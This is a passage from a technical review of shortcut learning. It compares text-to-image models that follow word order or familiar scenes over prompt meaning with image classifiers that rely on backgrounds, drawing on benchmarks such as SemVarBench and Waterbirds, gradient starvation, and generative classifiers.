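| In front, behind, above or below | 59.6 | 40.1 |
| On the opposite side | 68.5 | 18.8 |

When the two standpoints agree, changing the description lowers the score by about five points. When they are opposed, as when a person faces the viewer, it lowers the score by 50. The 74.1% rate of word-matching mentioned earlier comes from these opposed cases. With the corresponding viewer prompts, the models put the object on the word-matching side only 16.7% of the time, so the layout itself was not the obstacle.

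One rival explanation remains, because this score ignores which way the person faces. If the model draws the person from behind, an object on the left of the picture is on the person's left. The score would count the object's position as wrong, although the mistake is the person's orientation.

Wrong orientations explain only part of the problem. In the published results for prompts with a single relation, when GPT-Image-2 drew the person or object facing the right way, it placed the second object correctly in 94% of pictures for viewer prompts and 63% for other prompts. For Seedream 5.0, the figures were 94% and 69%.

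Matching "left" with the left side of the picture probably works for most captions, which would make it a shortcut in the usual sense. But Gu and colleagues did not count how captions use the word or retrain a model on different captions, so the claim that the shortcut comes from the training data is an inference.

### SemVarBench: comparing two kinds of rewording

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, combine changes of wording and changes of meaning in one score. Their benchmark, SemVarBench, has 648 test items, each with three similar sentences. One item contains:

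- the original, "An old person kisses a young person"
- a version with a different meaning, "A young person kisses an old person"
- a version with the same meaning, "A young person is kissed by an old person"

The image model draws one picture for each sentence. A vision-language model then rates how well a picture $I$ matches a sentence $T$, giving up to 50 points for the objects and up to 50 for their relations. Dividing by 100 gives a score $S(T,I)$ between 0 and 1. For the original sentence $T_a$ and another version $T_b$, the visual change is

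$$\gamma(T_a,T_b) = |S(T_a,I_b)-S(T_a,I_a)| + |S(T_b,I_b)-S(T_b,I_a)|$$

In words, it measures how much each sentence's score changes when one picture replaces the other. The causal effect of meaning is the change produced by the version with a different meaning, $T_{\text{diff}}$, minus the change produced by the version with the same meaning, $T_{\text{same}}$:

$$\kappa = \gamma(T_a,T_{\text{diff}}) - \gamma(T_a,T_{\text{same}})$$

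In the kissing example, the formula gives 0.5 to a picture with the right people in the wrong roles and 1 to a fully correct picture.

| What the model follows | Change when meaning differs | Change when meaning stays | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Order of mention (the first-named person does the kissing) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiarity (always the same scene) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

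A low $\kappa$ can therefore result from either of two very different shortcuts, or from a model's inability to draw a kiss, so the two components are more informative than their difference. The next table gives the results for seven of the 13 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | Average match with prompt | Change when meaning differs | Change when meaning stays | $\kappa$ |
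|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| SDXL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| FLUX-dev | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

DALL-E 3's pictures matched their prompts best on average, but meaning had little effect on them. In every model, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed the picture considerably. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models respond mainly to word order rather than meaning.

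The score does not fully support that conclusion. With one picture per sentence, some of the change is due to chance, and the absolute values in the formula turn every chance difference into a positive number. Generating two pictures from the same sentence would show how large this effect is. The versions that keep the meaning also differ more from the original text, with an average edit distance of 32, compared with 13 for the versions that change the meaning. A model that reacts to any change in the text will therefore have a lower $\kappa$ than it would if both kinds of version changed the text equally.

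The absolute values also discard the direction of the change, so a model that always reversed the roles would get a perfect $\kappa$ of 1. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with models that are consistently wrong about an attribute such as colour, and recommend reading $\kappa$ together with the average match.

Performance varies greatly by type of meaning. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Ideogram 2 scored 0.37 on items where colours swap places but only 0.07 on relations in general. Its score for directions of movement, such as jumping towards or away from a river, was −0.02.

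### A dog chasing a cat, and the reverse

A smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues is easier to interpret because it counts what each picture shows. They asked two commercial models for 30 pictures of a dog chasing a cat and 30 of a cat chasing a dog. A picture counted as correct only if both animals were running in the same direction, with the chaser named in the prompt behind and clearly in pursuit.

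| Model and prompt | Correct | Roles reversed | No interaction | Running in different directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, dog chasing cat | 21 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| DALL-E 3, cat chasing dog | 4 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| CogView-3-Plus, dog chasing cat | 8 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| CogView-3-Plus, cat chasing dog | 0 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

DALL-E 3's success rate fell from 70% to 13% when the prompt asked for a cat chasing a dog instead of a dog chasing a cat. The model can draw both animals and a chase, and the reversed scene is physically possible. However, its most common error was to draw no chase at all, rather than the familiar scene. When it did draw a chase for the reversed prompt, the dog was the chaser in nine of 13 pictures, so the familiar scene influenced the output but did not fully determine it.

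CogView-3-Plus is a clearer case of an override. It drew 26 chases across both prompts, and the dog was the chaser in all of them. Order of mention cannot explain this, because the cat came first in half of the prompts. The model drew a dog chasing a cat more often when the prompt described a cat chasing a dog.

### Does balanced training remove the error?

Zhu and colleagues also tried to intervene on the suspected cause by fine-tuning SDXL on 40 pictures of a cat chasing a mouse and 40 of a mouse chasing a cat. DALL-E 3 could not reliably draw a mouse chasing a cat, so designers corrected 31 of its pictures of that scene by hand and assembled the other nine from vector graphics.

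After this training, SDXL drew a cat chasing a mouse correctly in 14 of 30 pictures, up from two, and a mouse chasing a cat in ten, up from none. The improvement hardly carried over to other pairs. When the prompt described a bull chasing a man or a man chasing a bull, only two or three of 30 pictures were correct in each direction. Training on cats and dogs, with 80 pictures of each direction, gave similar results for unfamiliar pairs. The researchers conclude that the underlying problem is understanding relations, not unbalanced data.

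This experiment cannot settle that question. Before training, SDXL usually failed to draw even the common scene, often because an animal was missing, so its output gives little information about which direction of the chase it tends to draw. A few dozen pictures are also unlikely to offset everything the model learned from its original captions.

One detail does support a preference for the familiar direction, which became visible once SDXL could draw chases. After balanced training, SDXL reversed the roles in six of the 30 pictures for a mouse chasing a cat, but in none for a cat chasing a mouse.

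Training can also make a model more sensitive to wording without making it better at distinguishing meanings. Zhu and colleagues used preference training to make SDXL favour the picture that matches a sentence over one made for a sentence with a different meaning. When they trained the text encoder this way on items about height, the change in the pictures rose from 0.34 to 0.40 where the meaning differed, but from 0.23 to 0.53 where the meaning stayed the same. As a result, $\kappa$ fell from 0.10 to −0.13.

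### Separating order, familiarity and meaning

An image model could draw "a cat chases a mouse" correctly by using the sentence's meaning, by treating the first noun as the actor, or by producing the familiar scene. A passive sentence puts the actor second, and swapping the roles makes the scene unfamiliar. Combining active and passive wording with usual and swapped roles gives four prompts.

| Prompt | Following order of mention | Following familiarity | Following meaning |
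|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat chases a mouse" | Cat chases | Cat chases | Cat chases |
| "a mouse is chased by a cat" | Mouse chases | Cat chases | Cat chases |
| "a mouse chases a cat" | Mouse chases | Cat chases | Mouse chases |
| "a cat is chased by a mouse" | Cat chases | Cat chases | Mouse chases |

The last prompt is the hardest because both shortcuts lead to the wrong picture. A passive prompt with the common direction reveals only reliance on word order, and an active prompt with the rare direction reveals only reliance on familiarity.

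The four results also yield an estimate of each influence. Let $P$ be the percentage of chases in which the cat is the chaser. Its subscripts give the voice (a for active, p for passive) and the direction (c for common, r for rare). If a model follows order in a share $o$ of pictures, familiarity in a share $f$ and meaning in a share $m$, and guesses in the rest, then

$$o = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ac}+P_{pr}-P_{pc}-P_{ar})$$

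$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ac}+P_{pc}-P_{ar}-P_{pr})$$

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ac}+P_{pc}+P_{ar}+P_{pr}) - 100$$

Evaluators have to count pictures without a chase separately. Otherwise a model's inability to draw the scene, which was DALL-E 3's main problem with the cat chasing the dog, would look like a preference for one direction of chase.

This design can also separate two tendencies that produce the same layout for active sentences. If a model draws the cat on the left for "a cat chases a mouse", it may be placing either the first-named animal or the actor there. For "a mouse is chased by a cat", a model that places the first-named animal on the left would draw the mouse there, while one that places the actor on the left would draw the cat there, provided that it draws the roles correctly.

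A model may understand passives less well than actives, and the formulas above would partly count this weakness as order-following. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested sentences with an invented verb and found that language models were less accurate on passives than on actives, while people showed no reliable difference. A text encoder taken from a language model might have the same weakness.

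Passive prompts about a pair in which neither is the usual chaser, such as a boy and a girl, would help to distinguish a model that can't interpret the passive from one that treats the first-named child as the chaser. The first would have to guess, so about half of its chases would be correct, while the second would fall well below half.

Nobody appears to have run the full design on image generators. *The BLA Benchmark* (2023) uses active and passive sentences, such as "the monkey scratches the mouse" and its passive, but it tests whether multimodal models understand pictures, not whether they can draw them. Items like the kissing example in SemVarBench contain three of the four combinations, lacking only the passive of the reversed scene. However, Zhu and colleagues do not report passives separately from other rewordings, and many of their items have no familiar direction. Malakouti and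 Kovashka call their substitute scenes "active" and "passive", but all the sentences are in the active voice.

### Does planning before drawing help?

Many systems now have a language model rewrite the prompt or plan the picture before the image model starts. If the pictures improve, the image model might be relying less on its shortcut, or the plan might have turned the request into one where the shortcut does no harm. For example, if the plan replaces "3 and 9 on a clock" with "a clock with the 9 on the left and the 3 on the right", the image model only has to put each number on the stated side. It may still handle prompts that don't state the sides as it did before.

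Gu and colleagues compared several such methods using 120 of their prompts written from a person's or object's perspective. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, rewrote each prompt to state where the object should appear from the viewer's perspective. Three image models then generated the images.

| Method | One relation (%) | Two standpoints mixed (%) | Chained relations (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
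| Original prompt | 30.0 | 31.7 | 13.3 | 25.0 |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.5 | 35.8 | 10.8 | 28.0 |
| Rewritten prompt, kept only if the picture improves | 34.2 | 38.3 | 15.0 | 29.2 |

In the chained prompts, the model has to work out one object's orientation before it can place another. Plain rewriting seemed to worsen results on these prompts, as did the five other planning and feedback methods in the comparison. But the differences are small. If the prompts were divided equally among the three levels, each level has 120 pictures per method, so the improvement from 13.3% to 15.0% is only two pictures.

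The overall gain is also modest compared with what a perfect rewrite could achieve. On the full benchmark, the same three image models averaged 44.8% when the prompts used the viewer's standpoint and 26.8% when they did not. Plain rewriting recovered three of those 18 points, and checking the pictures recovered about four. Either the language model often converted the directions wrongly, or the rewritten prompts were harder to follow than the benchmark's own viewer prompts. Gu and colleagues note that a rewrite can also change the required orientation by mistake, but they do not report how often each problem occurred.

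For roles, Malakouti and Kovashka tested two methods that guide SDXL with a language model. RPG rewrites the prompt and assigns each object to its own region of the picture. SLD checks a finished picture for errors, then moves, adds or removes objects.

| Method | Fit with requested rare scene | Fit with common scene | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 56.6 | 79.7 | 23.1 |
| SDXL with RPG | 56.6 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
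| SDXL with SLD | 56.8 | 73.4 | 16.6 |

Both methods made the pictures fit the common scene less well but did not make them fit the requested scene better. A plan can put the mouse behind the cat, but a chase involves more than position. Even on questions about relative position, RPG's pictures favoured the common scene by 8.9 points, compared with 12.1 for SDXL alone, so controlling the regions did not reliably produce the requested relation.

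This suggests that a picture can contradict its own plan, but the scores don't prove it, because they don't show whether the plans were right. The clocks described earlier are a more direct example, with the requested times in their date windows but their hands at 10:10. Another option is to correct the picture afterwards. *FoR-SALE* (2025) generates a picture in the normal way, then edits it to fix errors about whose left or right the prompt meant. This improves the result without removing the image model's original tendency.

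A controlled test would record the plan and score it separately from the picture. It would also give the image model several plans that describe the same layout in different orders. If planning had removed the left-first rule, the order should make no difference. Giving the model a deliberately wrong plan would show whether it follows the plan or falls back on patterns learned in training.

### Scores that miss direction

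Many automatic scores measure whether a picture contains the right objects but barely change when the relation between those objects is wrong. Gokhale and colleagues tested this by reversing the relation in each prompt, for example by changing "left" to "right", and scoring the same picture against the new prompt. For DALL-E 2's pictures, CLIPScore, which compares CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text, changed by an average of 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

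Even a perfectly accurate score, with 1 for a correct picture and 0 for any other, would have changed by only about 0.12 on average, because many of those pictures were wrong to begin with. DALL-E 2 got the relation right in 37.9% of all pictures and wrong, with both objects present, in 26.0%. The change of 0.12 is still more than 60 times the change in CLIPScore.

Asking a vision-language model to judge the whole picture is better but still unreliable. In the validation test by Gu and colleagues, the model's verdict matched people's on 65.0% of pictures, and about a third of the pictures it accepted were wrong. Agreement rose to 87.1% when separate programs located the objects and estimated depth, and the model judged only which way things faced.

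The choice of judge also affects SemVarBench scores. Ideogram 2 has a $\kappa$ of 0.20 with GPT-4o as the judge but 0.09 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a sample of 20 items per model, human raters gave Ideogram 2 and CogView-3-Plus 0.19 each, close to GPT-4o's figure, and DALL-E 3 0.03. For CogView-3-Plus, the item-level correlation between human and automatic scores ranged from 0.27 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.54 with GPT-4o. The automatic scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for diagnosing a single image.

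Averaging can hide a shortcut even when the individual ratings are sound. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on items about direction. On one of several test sets of pictures, the match rose from 0.768 to 0.841 for the original sentences but fell for both kinds of rewording. The average match still rose slightly, from 0.786 to 0.798, while the causal effect fell from 0.05 to −0.04. Reporting each version separately would have shown the problem, as separate accuracies for aligned and reversed prompts do in OTS-Bench.

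A judge that shares the image model's bias is harder to detect. If it is biased toward cats chasing mice, it may accept a picture of a cat chasing a mouse for the prompt "a mouse chasing a cat", which hides role collapse, or reject a correct picture of that prompt, which exaggerates it. A judge can make either error and still agree closely with people on ordinary pictures, so the validation set needs enough correct pictures of unusual scenes, including some made by hand.

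Training judges on captions with swapped roles might help, but it can create a new shortcut. *BEiTScore* (2026), a paper on automatic caption scoring, includes instructions for a language model to produce such errors. One example changes a woman holding a book into a book holding a woman. A judge could learn to reject that caption as absurd without looking at the picture, and would then also reject a correct drawing of a mouse chasing a cat. Preventing this would require training data that includes pictures that match unusual captions.

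A simpler precaution is to withhold the prompt and ask the judge which animal is chasing the other, with "neither" as a possible answer. The prompt then cannot bias the judge's answer, although the judge may still be biased towards answering "cat".

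## Comparison with shortcut learning in classifiers

A model that reports which animal in a picture is chasing the other is a classifier, and much of what researchers know about shortcuts comes from classifiers. In the standard example, the cue is the background of a photograph and the evidence is the bird in front of it. The two conflict much as the cue and the evidence do in the clock prompt.

### Birds on the wrong background

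*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to separate waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are in a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds in a forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

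A network that looked only at the background would be right about 95% of the training pictures and wrong about all 240 exceptions. An average hides this, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for picture $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $g$ runs over the four combinations of bird and background. The network was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, pretrained on other photographs. After standard training on Waterbirds, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

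Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, report all four groups for a weaker baseline network.

| Bird | Matching background (%) | Conflicting background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 95.3 | 40.8 |
| Waterbird | 77.0 | 12.5 |

These figures can be analyzed in the same way as the results for aligned and reversed prompts in OTS-Bench. Accuracy averages 86.1% on matching backgrounds and 26.7% on conflicting ones, so the background effect is 59.5 points and the bird effect is 12.8. For real-world layouts, the image generators had order effects of 53.6 to 79.5 points and grounding effects of −5.2 to 11.9. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but this classifier depends on its cue about as heavily as the generators do on theirs.

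Gowda and colleagues also inserted a fixed block from a language model between the vision network and its final layer. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose to 20.2%. The bird effect nearly doubled, to 24.9 points, while the background effect hardly changed, at 58.6 points. The network had become better at recognising birds but still relied on the background almost as much as before.

### Why the network stops learning about birds

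Classifiers usually train with a loss called cross-entropy. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$ and a network output $f(x)$, the loss for one picture and the size of its gradient are

$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-y f(x)}\right) \qquad\qquad \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}} = 1-p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient determines how strongly a picture changes the network. Once the network is 99% sure of the right answer, a picture has a fiftieth of the influence it had when the network was undecided.

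A rough calculation shows what this does to Waterbirds. Suppose the network has learned only the background, which gives the right answer in a share $\rho$ of pictures, and that its confidence matches that reliability. The usual pictures then have a gradient of $1-\rho$ each, and the exceptions have a gradient of $\rho$. If the bird is equally informative in every picture, the total pressure to learn about birds, relative to the start of training, is

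$$\frac{\rho(1-\rho)+(1-\rho)\rho}{1/2} = 4\rho(1-\rho)$$

At $\rho = 0.95$ this is 19%, and without any exceptions it would be zero. Half of the remaining pressure comes from the 240 exceptions, and a large network can remove that half by memorising those pictures one by one. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but this accuracy did not carry over to new pictures.

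*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for this effect. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding standard regularisation made no difference.

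The paper defines starvation through the network's final response $z_j^*$ to feature $j$ and the strength $s_i$ of another feature $i$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{\partial z_j^*}{\partial (s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. For a simplified network with two linked features, the paper proves that the stronger one always starves the weaker. Its remedy is to penalise large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident, so pictures that it already gets right continue to influence it.

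Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\right]$$

This raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to only 76.9%, because a network that has memorised every picture has almost no loss in any group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, before the network could memorise much, group DRO reached 86.0% and standard training fell to 6.7%. Without memorisation, standard training misclassified most of the exceptions, which is consistent with the calculation above.

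### Cues that are reliable early in training

If an early shortcut reduces the pressure to learn anything else, the cue's reliability at the start of training should matter. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small photographs from ten classes, each overlaid with one of ten textures. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on coloured circles.) In the first phase of training, the texture matched the object's class with a set probability. In the second phase, it always matched. The test pictures paired each object with a texture that pointed to a different class.

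| Match in first phase | After first phase: object chosen (%) | After first phase: texture chosen (%) | After one pass of second phase: object chosen (%) | After one pass of second phase: texture chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| 25% | 24.3 | 29.0 | 1.7 | 94.1 |
| 50% | 15.4 | 55.8 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| 75% | 8.8 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

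When the texture was right only a quarter of the time, the networks already classified pictures by texture about as often as by object. Training with an unreliable texture in the first phase protected the networks from the shortcut, but one pass through pictures in which the texture was always right removed most of the protection, and after 48 passes every network classified by texture every time. Degrading the pictures in the first phase while leaving the texture predictive did not help.

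The second phase was extreme, since it contained no exceptions. Even so, if developers fine-tune an image generator on mirrored pictures and later train it on ordinary captions, in which the first-named thing is usually on the left, the old rule may come back. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Learned but outweighed

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. They used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

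| Training pictures | Worst group, normal backgrounds (%) | Worst group, grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

On grey backgrounds, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one that had never seen an exception. The last row also shows that a low worst-group score is not proof of a shortcut. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned the link between birds and habitats from Waterbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on normal pictures, apparently because the unfamiliar scenery made the birds harder to recognise.

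Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the network must already have contained the information about birds but given it too little weight.

This is consistent with gradient starvation, which concerns how strongly a feature affects the network's output, because the earlier layers can represent a feature that the output barely uses. The network may also have learned much about birds from pretraining on ImageNet. To study networks without this pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image below. When the digit always agreed with the label during training, the network ignored the lower half and misclassified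 every test picture in which the digit and label disagreed. Training a new last layer could still recover the lower half when it contained a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it contained a car or truck. A perfect shortcut can therefore prevent a network from learning a difficult feature properly.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They agreed that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but found that the retrained classifier remained susceptible to spurious cues.

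### Classifying with a generator

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, took a different approach and changed what the model has to predict. A standard classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns the probability of a picture given a label, $p(x \mid y)$, and then chooses the label that makes the picture most likely. With a diffusion model and equally common labels, the rule is

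$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The program adds noise to the picture, has the model estimate that noise with the label "waterbird" and again with "landbird", and picks the label with the smaller error. For Waterbirds, it averaged the error across 100 noise samples per label.

Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and used no knowledge of the shortcut to tune them. They compared the generative classifier with standard training and three methods designed to resist shortcuts, on five benchmarks. Besides Waterbirds, these cover hair colour in portraits (CelebA), tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital (Camelyon), satellite images (FMoW) and toxic comments (CivilComments). The first three columns of figures give accuracy where the shortcut fails or the setting changes.

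| Benchmark | Standard (%) | Best of the three other methods (%) | Generative (%) | Ordinary test data: standard / generative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 / 96.8 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 / 91.2 |
| Camelyon | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 / 98.3 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 / 62.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 / 79.8 |

The generative classifier leads on all five, although by only half a point on CelebA, and on CivilComments it loses almost 11 points on ordinary data. The standard score of 32.2% on Waterbirds is far below the 60.0% and 74.9% reported by the earlier teams because these networks had no previous training. Last-layer retraining, one of the three other methods, had no group labels here, so it could balance only the two kinds of bird and not their backgrounds. Its score of 31.6% on Waterbirds is therefore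 weak evidence about the method as Kirichenko and colleagues designed it.

To find out why the generative classifier does better, Li and colleagues measured gradients during training on CivilComments, though not on Waterbirds. In the standard classifier, the gradient from comments that fit the shortcut soon fell to almost zero, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then declined too. In the generative classifier, the gradients from the two groups were similar throughout and rose slightly. A generative model can always improve its prediction of a picture or text, so easy examples keep contributing to training.

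Two other explanations have less support. The first is that learning to predict text gives a model better features in general. When Li and colleagues trained a model to predict each comment and then its label, worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for predicting the label alone and 61.4% for predicting the comment from the label. The second is that the image generator benefited from its size, since it had 395 million parameters and the smallest standard classifier had 26 million. But larger standard classifiers did no better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, and the three text models were all the same size.

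### When the advantage disappears

Li and colleagues also built a toy problem simple enough to analyse. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and three kinds of feature:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2) \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = \begin{cases} \;\;\,yB & \text{with probability } 0.9\\ -yB & \text{with probability } 0.1\end{cases} \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$$

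The core feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15, small enough that this feature alone determines the label. The shortcut feature has size $B$ and points to the wrong label in 10% of cases, and 1,024 noise features with a variance of 0.36 carry no information. The standard classifier was logistic regression, and the generative one was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. The two did about equally well on ordinary data, but the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it noticeably until it had been trained on thousands.

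The result reversed when they raised $\sigma$ to 0.6. The generative classifier then did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary data and exceptions, because it weights each independent feature by the difference between the two class averages divided by the variance within a class. With unlimited data, a typical core feature adds $2/\sigma^2$ to the score, and the shortcut adds $1.6/0.36$, or 4.4, regardless of $B$. At $\sigma = 0.15$, the core feature adds 88.9, twenty times as much as the shortcut. At $\sigma = 0.6$, it adds 5.6, and the classifier would get only 63% of the exceptions right.

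A generative classifier therefore favours whichever feature is most consistent within a class. That helps when the bird is a more consistent sign of the label than the background, and can hurt when it is not. Low noise also favours the standard classifier, which is then less likely to overfit. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in general.

The results on real images also depend on how the images are compressed. Li and colleagues' diffusion models work on images compressed by a pretrained autoencoder. Replacing it with a simple method fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the standard result, but raised accuracy on Camelyon from 90.8% to 93.8%.

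No independent team appears to have repeated the Waterbirds experiment. The nearest follow-up, *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets but did not test for shortcuts. Large generative classifiers beat standard discriminative ones when data was scarce, but among the smallest models, only the discriminative ones kept improving with more data.

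The strongest opposing evidence comes from *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026), which used Stable Diffusion 2 as a ready-made classifier. The paper compared it with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model with the same text encoder, on photographs with altered backgrounds.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | OpenCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
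| Altered colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Altered texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

Altering the background lowered Stable Diffusion's score by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by only 6 to 7. Fathi and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. The same weakness appeared when one object in a scene was much larger than the others.

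This shows that a model can represent the whole picture and still give the background too much weight. It does not refute Li and colleagues, because their Waterbirds model learned from a few thousand labelled pictures with a known correlation, while Stable Diffusion learned from web captions. The altered backgrounds were also strange rather than typical of another class.

### Why image generators still take shortcuts

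Generative training helped classifiers avoid shortcuts, but image generators trained with nearly the same loss still learn to put the first-named object on the left. This is probably because the cue is in the prompt, rather than in the image as it is for classifiers. This explanation is an inference from how the models train and doesn't appear in any of these papers.

| Model | Input | What the model must predict | Where the shortcut cue is |
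|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | Picture | Label | Input |
| Generative classifier | Label | Picture | Prediction target |
| Text-to-image generator | Prompt | Picture | Input |

A standard classifier can ignore most of its input as long as it predicts the right label. A generative classifier has to predict the whole picture, so it cannot rely on the background alone. A text-to-image generator also has to predict the whole picture, but the shortcut cue is in the prompt. The loss does not require the model to account for every part of the prompt, because using a detail lowers the loss only as far as it helps the model predict the picture.

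That reward is limited for layout. At steps with little noise, the training picture already shows what is on the left, so the network doesn't need the prompt. It learns to get layout from words only at the noisiest steps, and few captions at those steps have a word order that conflicts with a fact about the scene. The gradients that Li and colleagues measured would not help, because a persistent gradient can come from the texture of a feather as easily as from a neglected part of the prompt.

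Following word order is also good modelling when nothing else determines the layout. If the first-named thing is on the left in 89% of captioned pictures, an ideal model should put it there 89% of the time. A clock is different, because the model also has evidence from all the clocks it has seen. Under a reversed prompt, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{correct layout})}{P(\text{mirrored layout})} = \frac{\text{odds that a pictured clock is the right way round}}{\text{odds that the first-named thing is on the left}}$$

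Suppose that 99% of pictured clocks are the right way round and that people name clock digits in the same order as other things. The odds of the correct layout are then 99 to 1 divided by about 8 to 1, or about 12 to 1, so an ideal model would draw it 92% of the time. FLUX-dev has higher odds on open prompts, about 17 to 1, but it should still get 85% of reversed prompts right. Its accuracy across real-world layouts was 24.7%. Neither faithful modelling of the captions nor the amplification seen on open prompts can explain a gap that large.

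Other results fit this account to varying degrees. Removing colour words from captions made small generators ignore the word "blue", even though they still had to predict every pixel, so the generative loss did not prevent a shortcut in the text. Li and colleagues also tracked a portrait generator whose only input was a hair-colour label. It became more likely to draw blond men, who are rare in the data, as training continued, which suggests that it was learning to separate hair colour from gender. They show this for a single starting noise, so it is only an illustration.

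Fathi and colleagues' result fits this argument less well. If predicting the whole picture were enough to prevent shortcuts within it, Stable Diffusion should not have depended so heavily on backgrounds. The argument explains why a generative classifier has to learn about the bird, but not how much weight it will give the bird.

A direct test, which nobody appears to have tried, would use an image generator to classify clocks. It would add noise to a normal clock and to its mirror image, then compare the model's denoising errors under the prompt "3 and 9 on a clock". If the error were smaller for the normal clock, the model would have learned the right distribution, and the shortcut would arise during generation, for example through guidance. If the error were smaller for the mirrored clock, the model would have learned the shortcut itself.

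### Point by point

| | Classifier | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cue is | In the picture, such as the background | In the prompt, such as which noun comes first |
| What counts as an error | Any wrong label | A picture that contradicts the prompt, the input picture or a fixed fact; an open prompt allows a default |
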